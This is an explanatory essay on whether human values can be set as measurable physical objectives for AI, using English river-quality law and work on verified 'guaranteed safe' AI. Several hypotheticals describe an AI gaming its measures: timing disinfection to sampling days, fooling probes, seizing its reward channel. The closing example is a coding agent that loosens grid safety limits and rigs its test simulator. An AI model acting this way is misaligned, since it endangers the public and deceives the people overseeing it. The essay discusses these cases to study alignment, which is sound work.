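# Physical outcomes as objectives for AI: which human values can be stated as measurable conditions

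## How a wish becomes a physical condition

A physical objective is an instruction to an AI system to bring about a material condition that instruments can check, such as a room at 20 °C or a river with plenty of oxygen and little ammonia. It is a topic in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want. Developers have to write an objective down before a system can work towards it, and what they write seldom covers everything they had in mind. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call this the specification problem: high-level human goals are hard to state formally, so the written objective only stands in for the intention behind it. Physical conditions could narrow this gap, since a thermometer gives the same reading whoever holds it, but whether they do depends on the value in question and on what a very capable system does with the measurements.

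Rivers make a good test case because governments have spent decades turning "clean" into numbers. Suppose a town tells an AI system to keep its river clean and gives it control of the sewage works, the sluices and a budget. Before anyone can score the system, somebody has to write a specification of the conditions it must satisfy.

### From "clean" to a set of numbers

Anglers want a clean river so that fish can live in it, and swimmers want one so that they don't get ill. Much of what both want can be measured through dissolved oxygen, ammonia, phosphorus, temperature and *E. coli*, a gut bacterium whose presence points to sewage or manure. Phosphorus feeds algae. Sewage carries ammonia, which can poison aquatic life and use up oxygen as it breaks down, according to the UK government paper *Pollution from water industry waste water significant water management issues*.

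In England and Wales, ministers decide what can go on such a list and the regulator chooses from it. Under *The Water Framework Directive (Standards and Classification) Directions (England and Wales) 2015* (2015), the Environment Agency, which regulates English rivers, judges each river by "appropriate indicators". These may be the ones most sensitive to the pressures on that river, together with the pollutants likely to be in it. Two neighbouring rivers can therefore face different tests, and a substance that nobody tests for cannot lower a river's score. The Rivers Trust, a charity, called for the monitoring of all rivers and chemicals in *Latest river monitoring data does not give full picture of river health* (Hatcher, 2026), arguing that risk-based selection misses problems.

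The safe level of ammonia varies between rivers, so the ministers set thresholds according to a river's altitude, its alkalinity (milligrams of calcium carbonate per litre, roughly the hardness of the water) and the fish that belong there. The table applies their limits for "good" to two invented rivers: a hard-water lowland river at 50 metres with an alkalinity of 220 and fish of the carp family, and a soft-water trout stream at 300 metres with an alkalinity of 20. The *E. coli* limit comes from a separate law, *The Bathing Water Regulations 2013* (2013).

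| Quantity | Lowland river | Trout stream | How the readings count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolved oxygen, % of saturation | at least 60 | at least 75 | may fall below for up to 10% of the time |
| Ammonia as nitrogen, mg per litre | 0.6 | 0.3 | must exceed it for less than 10% of the time |
| Reactive phosphorus, µg per litre | about 82 | about 28 | annual average |
| Temperature, °C | 28 | 23 | must exceed it for less than 2% of the year |
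| *E. coli*, colony-forming units per 100 ml | 1,000 | 1,000 | estimated 95th percentile of the samples |

The phosphorus figures differ from the others because the Directions set them with a formula instead of a fixed number. It simplifies to 3,500 × (R ÷ 3,500)^0.778, where R is the phosphorus that the site would have under reference conditions, the near-natural state against which ecologists compare it. The agency calculates R from alkalinity and altitude rather than measuring it, and for the lowland river it comes to about 28 µg per litre, a third of what the limit allows. The temperature limit also depends on a hypothetical state. A river counts as a trout river if the agency judges that trout and salmon would dominate it with no more than slight human disturbance, and that judgement changes the limit by five degrees.

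Where the agency takes its measurements depends on what the river is being assessed for. Under the amended *The Bathing Water Regulations 2013*, the Secretary of State lists the English waters where a large number of people are likely to bathe, and the agency must put its monitoring point where it expects most bathers. For the ecological classification, it must use data that represent the whole water body, as far as it reasonably can. A foul stretch where nobody swims can therefore count against the river's ecological classification without affecting its bathing classification.

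The times a standard covers matter as much as the places. A river can exceed its ammonia limit on 36 days of a year and still pass, however high the concentration is on those days. The agency must also discount data from a one-off incident if they would make the classification unrepresentative, so a spill that kills the fish in an afternoon may not affect the river's chemical score. The bathing rules set a season, which runs from 15 May to 30 September unless the minister sets other dates. They also let the agency suspend sampling during an "abnormal situation", an event that it would not expect more than once in four years on average.

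A threshold means little without a rule for combining measurements over time. For inland bathing waters, the *E. coli* limit is 1,000 for "good" but 900 for the lower class of "sufficient", because the 1,000 applies to the 95th percentile of the samples and the 900 to the 90th. This normally makes "good" the harder test. But if every sample contained exactly 950 units of *E. coli* and 350 of intestinal enterococci (the other bacteria that the regulations cover), the agency would, on a literal reading, have to classify the water as both "good" and "poor". Real samples vary too much for officials to worry about this, but a machine that searches for any arrangement satisfying the text might well find such cases.

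The last step is to combine the readings. The Directions set a river's ecological status by its worst element ("one out, all out"), except that chemistry alone cannot lower the status below "moderate". The River Foss in Yorkshire was rated moderate overall because of phosphate, although it was good on every other ecological indicator, according to Envirotec's *Just 14% of England's surface waters achieve good ecological status* (2026). Nationally, 14.3% of English water bodies have good ecological status, although 82% of the individual indicators are good or high, and about a third of the failures are due to a single element, according to the Environment Agency's *A complex picture, but a clearer path* (2026). If ministers had chosen to report the share of tests passed, the headline figure for the same water would have been 82%.

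The Environment Agency defends the rule as "deliberately precautionary", since a good oxygen result should not hide a bad phosphate result. That is a reasonable defence, but it depends on a judgement about which mistake is worse, which measurement cannot settle. The agency also warns against reading the fall from 16.3% in 2019 as a decline in the waters themselves. It has since removed old expert judgements and begun to use DNA methods to identify diatoms, a kind of algae, so some waters may have dropped a class because the agency now knows more about them, even though their condition has not changed.

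### The terms

The *state* of the world is how things are physically arranged at one moment, regardless of who or what caused it. The river's state includes the oxygen in every litre and the position of every fish. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions over time, so it also includes actions such as opening a sluice in March or paying a farmer to move his cattle. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical score, write a trajectory as s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, with s for states and a for actions.

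An *outcome-based objective* scores only results, not the actions that led to them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call such objectives consequentialist and define them as functions from outcomes to numbers. An outcome can cover any length of time, such as a full year of river readings, provided that the score ignores how the readings came about. A system told only to get ammonia below 0.6 mg per litre gets the same score whether it repairs the sewage works or closes the dairy that employs half the town. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, for example by rewarding the system for working the sluices as an experienced keeper would.

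A *constraint* is a condition that the system must never break, even when doing so would improve its results. For example, the town might forbid the system from draining the side channel where trout spawn, even if draining it would improve every reading downstream.

An *indicator* is a measured quantity that people use to judge something they do not measure directly, as the agency uses ammonia to judge whether a river is fit for fish. It becomes a *proxy* when someone makes it the objective in place of the thing they value. The ammonia reading becomes a proxy once the machine's score depends on it, even if the probe stays the same. *Proxy failure* occurs when the proxy improves but the thing it stands for does not, or gets worse. For example, a pump that bubbles air only past the oxygen probe would improve the reading but not the river. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika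 and Woodside, 2023) calls it "proxy gaming" when AI systems optimise a flawed objective to an extreme degree.

An indicator can be a poor measure of the value it stands for even when nobody is gaming it. In an earlier set of official figures for English rivers, *State of the water environment indicator B3*, ammonia was at good status in 92% of cases and dissolved oxygen in 82%, but fish in only 43%. The figures don't explain the gap, and fish suffer from weirs and lost habitat as well as from dirty water. But they suggest that a system could meet the two most obvious chemical conditions in most of the country without giving anglers the fish they want.

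### Three questions for any physical objective

A value is *expressible* if someone could write it as a function of physical states, often many states over time. Even the ammonia limit requires a year of states to determine whether the river exceeded 0.6 mg for less than a tenth of the time. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the system collects a reward at each step that depends only on that step. A percentile limit fits this badly because the penalty for one more bad day depends on how many the year has already had, so the designer would have to add a running count of bad days to the state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of writing objectives by which rankings of possible behaviour each can produce. Several can each express a task that the others cannot, and none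 both expresses everything the others can and is straightforward to optimise with current techniques. So a value may be expressible in principle and still not fit the form that a given training method requires.

A condition is *measurable* if available instruments can check it at acceptable cost and error. Whether they can depends on the value, the budget and the date, since a condition that no laboratory can test today may be routine to test in ten years.

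A measure is *robust* if it still tracks the value when a capable system optimises it. A measure that works well in ordinary use may not be robust. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation starts to work against the developer's intention. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed outcome-based objective will tend to produce catastrophic results where a random or simple system would be harmless. The proof's relevance depends on whether those conditions resemble the real world.

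Some values pass all three tests. A barge skipper wants two metres of water at the lock. That is a physical state, a painted gauge measures it, and anyone who doubts the gauge can use a pole. However cleverly a system goes about raising the water, the skipper gets what he wanted, because the depth does not stand in for something else. (The people upstream may get wet feet, but that is a different value and needs a condition of its own.)

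Another wish is that the farmers upstream agreed to the clean-up freely. A river cleaned up after a fair negotiation could be physically identical to one cleaned up after threats, so any function of the river's state must give both the same score. This value therefore seems to fail at the first question, although a wider description of the world that includes the farmers and their memories might capture the difference.

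The wish for a river with no harmful substance anywhere in it, at any hour, is easy to state as a set of concentrations, but those concentrations cannot all be measured. According to the paper *Pollution from water industry waste water significant water management issues*, many firms that discharge into the sewers do not know the full chemical make-up of their waste. A laboratory would therefore not have a complete list of substances to test for.

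Safe swimming, judged by *E. coli* counts, passes the first two questions but fails the third. The agency sets its sampling calendar before the season starts and must take each sample within four days after the planned date. A system with access to the calendar could disinfect the water upstream of the monitoring point on those days and leave a sewage leak running for the rest of the summer. This would produce excellent counts without making swimmers any safer.

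People disagree about how to use physical objectives. Some think AI systems should be given physical outcomes as objectives because people can check a result without knowing how to produce it. Others answer that a physical target, however well measured, leaves out most of what people value in the thing it describes. Others argue that certain values, such as fair treatment or a community's tie to its river, are not states of the world, so better instruments would not help. Some would use physical measures as limits for the system to stay within, instead of quantities for it to maximise.

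## The case for giving AI physical outcomes to achieve

People who favour physical objectives often start from a problem with the main alternative, which is to have people judge what an AI system does. Developers train chatbots partly in this way. People compare the system's answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Suppose the town scored the system managing its river by how councillors rated its quarterly reports. The system could raise its score by cleaning the river or by writing more pleasing reports, and writing the reports would often be easier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme version of the problem, in which a system that learns from human feedback takes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward.

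A system scored by an oxygen probe gains nothing by flattering the councillors, although it may gain by tampering with the probe. Other people can also check the reading, which they can't do with a councillor's opinion. The anglers can buy a test kit, or a university can send students with sample bottles, without understanding how the system chose its sluice settings. This matters more as systems become more capable, because people will still be able to read a gauge even if they can no longer follow the system's plans.

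Shared measurements also help people who distrust each other. Dalrymple and colleagues say countries could ratify nuclear treaties largely because each could verify that the others were not diverting nuclear activities to military use. They also argue that a written specification makes democratic oversight easier, because outsiders can read and object to it. If the town trained its system on councillors' ratings, critics would have to infer from the ratings what the system was supposed to achieve.

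Checking results can reveal harm too late, since the fish may be dead by the time the oxygen reading drops. The more ambitious supporters therefore want a guarantee before the system acts.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and 15 others, uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the world. A *safety specification* defines which of those changes are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the outputs satisfy the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that other people can audit.

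On the river, the AI system might propose a week's schedule of sluice openings. The world model would predict the range of flows and oxygen levels that could result, and the verifier would accept the schedule only if the whole range satisfied the specification. The system that proposed the schedule can remain a black box, because the guarantee comes from the check. Without a world model, the verifier could only check rules about the outputs themselves, such as "never open the third sluice more than halfway", and could not check the state of the water, which is what the town cares about.

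Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give. The lowest level has no explicit model, and developers rely on whatever assumptions are hidden in the training data. The levels above it are, in ascending order, black-box simulators, learned models that researchers can test against the scientific literature, causal models that experts have fully audited, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The highest level also has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. A developer can mix levels, with a rigorous model of the sensors and a looser one of the surroundings.

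People are hard to model, so the authors suggest that the model list everything a person might do rather than predict what they will do. The verifier must then check the plan against each possibility. The town's model would allow for a farmer spreading slurry on any day, and the verifier would reject a schedule that was safe only if he waited until Thursday.

The specifications have their own ranking, from none to a complete encoding of everything that humans might want in every context. Conditions on oxygen and ammonia belong somewhere in the lower half, among hand-written specifications for limited properties. The paper also requires that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. "Remove as much phosphorus as possible" would not qualify, because the system could always try to remove more. With "keep phosphorus below 80 µg per litre", a system gains nothing by removing more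 once it has met the limit.

The verifiers range from ad hoc testing, through automated tools that search for inputs on which the system fails, to a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think only the top three of their eleven levels give strong guarantees, because even long testing can miss a failure. They also recommend monitoring the system after release. If the river departs from the model's predictions, a simpler backup controller should take over, perhaps by returning the sluices to the old keeper's timetable.

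### A river specification in temporal logic

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing specifications in temporal logic, a notation for statements about when conditions hold. Two of its operators are enough to write a specification for a simple river. G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "at some moment from now on". Subscripts limit them to a period, so F₀₋₂₄ means "at some moment in the next 24 hours". An arrow means "if … then".

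In the table, O is dissolved oxygen and A is ammonia, both in mg per litre, and E is true at the moment a storm ends. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| G (O > 6) | Oxygen stays above 6 mg per litre at all times. |
| G (E → F₀₋₂₄ (A < 0.6)) | After any storm, ammonia is below 0.6 mg per litre at some moment within 24 hours. |
| G (E → F₀₋₂₄ G₀₋₄₈ (A < 0.6)) | After any storm, ammonia falls below 0.6 mg per litre within 24 hours and then stays there for 48 hours. |
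| P ≥ 0.99 [G₀₋₈₇₆₀ (O > 6)] | With a probability of at least 99%, oxygen stays above 6 mg per litre for a year. |

The two ammonia formulas differ because the shorter one is met even if ammonia dips below the limit for only a minute and then rises again. It could also be met by a system that has done nothing, if ammonia is low when the storm ends because the sewage has not yet arrived. The longer formula fixes most of this, but a second storm two days later can make the system violate it however well it performs. A careful author would lengthen the formula further with an exception for that case.

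The oxygen formula is stricter than English law, which allows some hours of low oxygen. G and F do not count hours, so the legal rule would again need a running count. Meeting the condition at all times may also be impossible. In a hot, dry August, no sluice schedule might keep oxygen above 6 mg per litre, and the verifier would have to reject every plan, including leaving the sluices alone. One way around this is to use a probability, as in the last row. Another is to apply the condition only while the flow stays above some minimum.

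Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme of that name, describes specifications that compare the system's effects with what would happen if it did nothing. For the river, the town could require that the system add no more than one in a thousand to the yearly chance of a mass fish death, compared with leaving the sluices alone. That requirement is reasonable, but no instrument can measure what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The answer has to come from the world model, so people could no longer use the anglers' test kits to settle a dispute over whether the system had complied.

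### Proofs from a machine that nobody trusts

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, claiming that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. They argue that no machine can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is, and that checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it was hard. People could therefore demand proofs of safety from a system whose motives they distrust, since a faulty proof would fail the check. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

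Tegmark and Omohundro propose building this check into machines. *Proof-carrying code* is software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification, and compliant hardware would run only such software. A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks a proof before it allows a physical action. The town could fit one to each sluice, so that the motor turned only after the hardware checked a proof that the opening would keep the flow within limits. People would write the specification with help from AI, and AI systems would write the code and the proof.

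In 2023 the two authors had to argue that machines would soon be good enough at proving things. They cited an OpenAI system that had proved 56.5% of the theorems in a standard library in 2020, and a group at Meta that had reached 82.6% two years later. They also listed easier tasks to start with, such as proving that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

The login example suits their method better than a river does, because a login system is made of code and a proof about the code covers nearly everything that matters. A proof about a sluice covers only a model of the river. "It can't do what's provably impossible" is therefore true within the model, but if the model is wrong, the real river may still do what the proof rules out.

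In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is. The comparison seems to support a weaker standard than proof. Regulators approve drugs on statistical evidence from trials, because nobody can derive a drug's effects on a patient from first principles. Statistical evidence may also have to suffice when an AI's objective is a physical outcome such as the condition of a river.

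### Physical targets that worked

Governments have set physical targets for decades without AI, and some have worked very well. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over Antarctica.

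The protocol also provided a good test of whether outsiders can check a result without trusting official reports. By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Scientists could sample the air without anyone's permission, and in 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that air measurements implied emissions had risen by roughly a quarter since 2012, although the official accounts had shown no problem. Other researchers used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards.

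The United States took a similar approach to sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress capped total emissions from power plants and let firms trade the right to emit. Plants had to measure the gas in their chimneys continuously and pay $2,000 for each ton over their allowance. The law let them choose how to cut emissions, so some fitted scrubbers and others bought coal with less sulphur. Schmalensee and Stavins, in *The SO₂ Allowance Trading System* (2013), report that power-plant emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 to 10.2 million tons, while coal-fired generation grew by 25%. Part of the fall was due to cheaper rail freight, which had made low-sulphur coal from the West more attractive.

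Most of the estimated benefit came from people breathing less fine sulphate dust, which was not quite what Congress had expected, while lakes and forests recovered slowly. This was a sort of proxy failure in reverse, because the measure brought a large unintended benefit. That was lucky, and a target could as easily have done great harm that nobody had thought of.

AI systems have also controlled physical equipment with measurable results. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes a learning system that DeepMind and Google used to run the cooling at two commercial sites. The system cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. In the same year, Degrave and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a system trained in a simulator had controlled the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor in Lausanne and held the plasma in the shapes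 they specified. The equivalent task at a sewage works would be to control the blowers so that oxygen in the tanks stays near a set level, using as little electricity as possible.

These cases suggest that physical targets can work, but they have features that a river may lack. A few stations can detect a change in global CFC-11 emissions because the air mixes the gas so thoroughly, whereas ammonia in a river can be high below one outfall and normal a mile upstream. A power station's emissions come from a limited number of chimneys, but phosphorus washes off fields across the catchment. The physics of a cooling plant is well understood, and a plasma simulator was good enough to train a controller that worked on the real machine, but nobody has an equally good simulator of a trout stream.

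### Poor models of living things

That last difference is central to Dickson's critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to work from. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data on the starting conditions, which are very hard to obtain. For the river, the data would have to cover what is in the mud, where the fish are and what the farms upstream are about to release.

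In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares what some of these proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly supports using AI to write verified software but does not think it can replace other work on AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that engineers may be unable to write accurate models of sensitive ecosystems by hand. They also accept that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic to humans, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

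They have three replies. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, which carries over into the guarantee. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that provably works in the model will work in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the town's model runs in hourly steps for a year, so n is 8,760. The guarantee is about 92% if ε is one in 100,000, and about 42% if ε is one in 10,000. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on a very small number, which for a river would itself be a guess.

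They also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This may be true of complicated plans, but a system can kill a river's fish by opening the wrong valve, without understanding the fish. Proving that the fish will survive requires a model that is right about everything that might kill them.

They also say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. I find this the best of the three arguments, although it supports writing the model down and letting people criticise it, and does not make the model more accurate.

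The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched and which has run since mid-2024. The programme was meant to test the design on physical systems. According to Ammann, it originally aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. That demonstration was meant to build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

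The plan has changed a good deal. ARIA (2025) cancelled the strand meant to develop specialised machine learning because it expected others to develop many of the capabilities without its help. Ammann reports that £18 million moved from that strand to tools for writing and checking proofs, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The agency then dropped a planned funding call for "cyber-physical" applications, in which software controls physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, by late 2026 the agency was instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, while letting its earlier physical projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, run to their scheduled end.

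Theoretical work relevant to rivers continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a University of Birmingham team working on certificates for temporal-logic claims, and Ammann's plan includes water and wastewater operations as a possible application. But the programme ends in 2027, and ARIA has not decided whether to open another call for applications before then.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress. A major public test of the idea on physical plant will now be smaller than planned, though this does not show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. Dalrymple has also become less hopeful about the timing. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that he told the *Guardian* the science needed to make advanced systems reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure.

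Ammann's plan also treats ecological models differently from control systems. For ecology, climate and similar fields, Ammann writes that researchers may have to verify "consistency" instead of "correctness". A consistent model of a trout stream does not contradict itself or the available evidence, but it may still wrongly predict that the trout will live.

### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even with a perfect model of the river, people would still have to decide what counts as harming it. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) contrasts harm with tensile stress, the pull on a material such as a steel cable. Engineers understand tensile stress mechanically and can measure it consistently, so their specifications closely match what they mean. The meaning of harm varies with context and with people's values, and Young claims to prove that no specification can ever capture it completely.

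The claim uses two quantities from information theory. H(O) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a situation is truly harmful, and I(O;I) is the amount of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem is that I(O;I) < H(O) whenever the truth about harm is "external" to the specification. In Young's example, people's labels for 1,000 medical cases have an uncertainty of 0.8 bits and the system's predictions remove 0.4 bits, which leaves a gap of 0.4 bits.

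Young gives only a sketch of a proof, and it assumes most of what it is meant to show. Young argues that the truth about harm is external, so it contains information that the specification lacks, and therefore the specification cannot capture all of it. If "external" means only that people outside the machine decide what harm is, the first step does not follow. The barge skipper, not the machine, decides what depth he needs, but "at least two metres" captures it exactly. If "external" means that some information is missing by definition, the theorem is true but does not show that harm is external in that sense. Standard information theory gives only I(O;I) ≤ H(O), which allows the specification to be complete. The theorem also fails in the trivial case where nothing is harmful, since both quantities are then zero.

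Young's other argument is more convincing and does not need the theorem. People mean different things by harm, and Young measures the spread of meanings as "semantic entropy". An angler may count a dead trout as harm and a farmer a flooded field, so a single specification is unlikely to satisfy both fully. But councillors who judged the system by eye would disagree in the same way. Supporters of physical objectives can fairly reply that a written limit at least lets the farmer see that the decision went against him.

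They can also reply that they do not need to define harm in general. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining it separately for each setting, using several specifications at once, or writing conditions that are stricter than safety requires. Limits on oxygen and ammonia are much closer to limits on tensile stress than to a definition of harm, and a guarantee about them would be useful even if it covered nothing else. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proxies for harm may not be robust, so a specification for a powerful system may have to be very accurate. Their examples include a "climate agent" that must stabilise the climate without compromising "the health of the ecosystem", but they do not say what a verifier would check to establish that an ecosystem was healthy.

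## The case that a physical target leaves out most of what people value

A town that can't define a healthy river ecosystem could set targets only for what it can measure, such as oxygen and ammonia levels, and hope that an AI system pursuing them would also help the rest of the river, or at least not harm it. Critics of physical targets think that outcome becomes less likely as the system becomes more capable, because a capable system can meet the targets in ways the town never considered.

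The best-known version of the argument is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by one of the founders of AI alignment. It describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is inside. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck.

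The pump also has a regret button, and it avoids futures in which the owner presses that button. In the story, a burning beam crushes the owner before he can reach the button, so it makes no difference. A town that told its system to avoid complaints would have a similar problem, because people don't complain about harm they haven't noticed.

Yudkowsky explains the failure by saying that people don't think to rule out plans they would never consider. A passer-by might refuse to go into the fire, but it wouldn't occur to him to blow up the building. Similarly, a town that wants ammonia below 0.6 mg per litre probably won't think to forbid a pipe that carries its sewage to the next valley. It can later add rules against the pipe and against closing the dairy, but each rule covers only a plan that somebody has already imagined. Yudkowsky compares adding such rules to teaching a computer arithmetic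 by listing sums one at a time, and concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

That conclusion is stronger than the story supports. Suppose the fire brigade has a 30% chance of getting the mother out within 20 minutes, and an explosion has a one-in-a-million chance of throwing her out. If the owner asks only that she be outside by then, and the pump doesn't change the relative chances of these two outcomes, a rescue is 300,000 times as likely as an explosion. He got the explosion because he asked for as much distance as possible, which favours outcomes that would otherwise almost never happen. A modest wish for something fairly likely may therefore be safe. There is less reason to expect safety if the system picks plans by speed or cost instead of ordinary likelihood, or if the wish is for something that would hardly ever happen by itself, such as a spotless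 river within a year.

### Trading away what the target omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about when an incomplete wish must go wrong, which a story cannot show. In their model the world has several attributes, and people are better off with more of any of them. Each attribute has a minimum level, and limited resources prevent all of them from increasing forever. The designer gives the system a target that mentions only some of the attributes, and the system maximizes it.

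The theorem applies to any incomplete target that is continuous and always rewards more of what it mentions. It needs two further conditions. First, the set of possible states that are at least as good as any chosen level must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Second, the lowest possible value of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. Under these conditions, fully optimising the target leaves people at or below the chosen level, however low that level is and whatever method the system uses.

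Ordinary diminishing returns are usually enough to produce compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider how much extra value people get from each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute. If this amount falls towards zero as the attribute grows, the first condition holds, given some technical assumptions about how values and costs add up.

For example, suppose the river town's true value is ln(oxygen) + ln(fish diversity) + ln(farm livelihoods), with each attribute on an invented scale. The logarithms give diminishing returns, so going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 10 to 20. Land, water and money limit the total of the three attributes to 30. The town forgets the farmers and gives its system the target ln(oxygen) + ln(fish diversity).

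| State of the town | Oxygen | Fish diversity | Farm livelihoods | Target | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 4.83 |
| Spare resources used up | 12.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 5.05 | 6.66 |
| Farms badly squeezed | 14.5 | 14.5 | 1 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| Farms nearly gone | 14.95 | 14.95 | 0.1 | 5.41 | 3.11 |
| Best possible | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |

At the start, the town is using only half its resources, so the system can improve the river without taking any from the farms, and the target and the true value rise together. Once the spare resources are gone, the system can raise the target only by taking resources from the farmers. Between the second row and the fourth, the target rises by 0.36 and the true value falls by 3.55, but anyone watching only the target would see steady improvement throughout.

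The outcome depends on how far livelihoods can fall. The town ends up worse off than it started only if they fall below about 0.58. If a law kept them from falling below 1, the system would stop at the third row, and the town would still have gained from its carelessly chosen target. Without such a law, the system could push livelihoods arbitrarily close to zero, and the true value would fall without limit.

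Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their target includes only the first two because the others are hard to measure. As the system optimizes the target, overall value rises, levels off and then drops, and the same happens whichever two attributes the target includes. The loss in this example is limited, unlike the unlimited loss in the theorem, because the resources each attribute uses equal its square, so the system gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero. If it pushed diversity and well-being to zero, overall value would be about 14, compared with a possible 20.

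The model also assumes that every attribute uses up shared resources. In practice, improving one attribute sometimes improves another. For example, a cleaner river may attract anglers who spend money at the farm shop. The theorem is about where the system ends up if it never stops, so it does not cover a target with a stopping point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the system leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. In the example, the system would then stop at the second row, with a true value of 6.66. The town would not have to say what livelihoods are worth, only that they must not change. But someone has to identify everything that must not change, and they concede that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. This remedy also rules out some improvements, since the farmers have twice as much in the best possible state as they had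 at the start.

The other remedy is for people to revise the target at regular intervals. Revision alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, because in the worst case a system might wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the target, and people would do best to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" system, which gives up only as much of one thing as it needs to increase another. People can then make themselves better off by always targeting whatever they would currently gain most from increasing. In the second row, another unit of livelihoods is worth about 0.2 and another unit of oxygen or fish diversity about 0.08, so the town should switch the target to livelihoods.

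This works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not stop them from revising the target. The first condition could fail on a river, where a wrong sluice setting can kill the fish in an afternoon and the council may meet only once a month.

Combining the remedies gives a better result in the model. At each step people choose the attribute they would gain most from increasing and the one they would gain least from increasing, and the system trades the second for the first and holds everything else fixed. Starting from the second row, the system could keep fish diversity at 12.5 and trade oxygen for livelihoods until both were 8.75, which raises the true value to 6.86. Further rounds would bring the town as close as it liked to 10 of each. At every step the town needs to know how much it values the farms compared with the river, but only in its present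 situation, which is easier than saying in advance what it would want in every possible future.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable system to make it safe. In their setting, the designer scores possible outcomes before knowing which ones the system will be able to bring about. The system then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected score. For the river, an outcome might be a complete record of the next year, and a plan might be a rule for setting the sluices as events unfold. Each outcome has a true value between −1 and 1, which the designer's score approximates.

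Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. "Contemporary value" is the most that people could expect from a system that acted without any knowledge of the world or of what they wanted. "Primordial value" is what they could expect if a very capable system maximised a score unrelated to their wishes. Marklund and colleagues think the primordial value is usually much lower. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it.

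They then place a safety threshold between the baselines and call any result below it catastrophic, which is a broader use of the word than most people's. If the threshold were at the top of its range, a result slightly worse than a useless system's would count as catastrophic.

The main example is a coding agent at an electricity company, scored on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts occur because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger the shutdowns. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both scores look excellent until there is a disastrous blackout.

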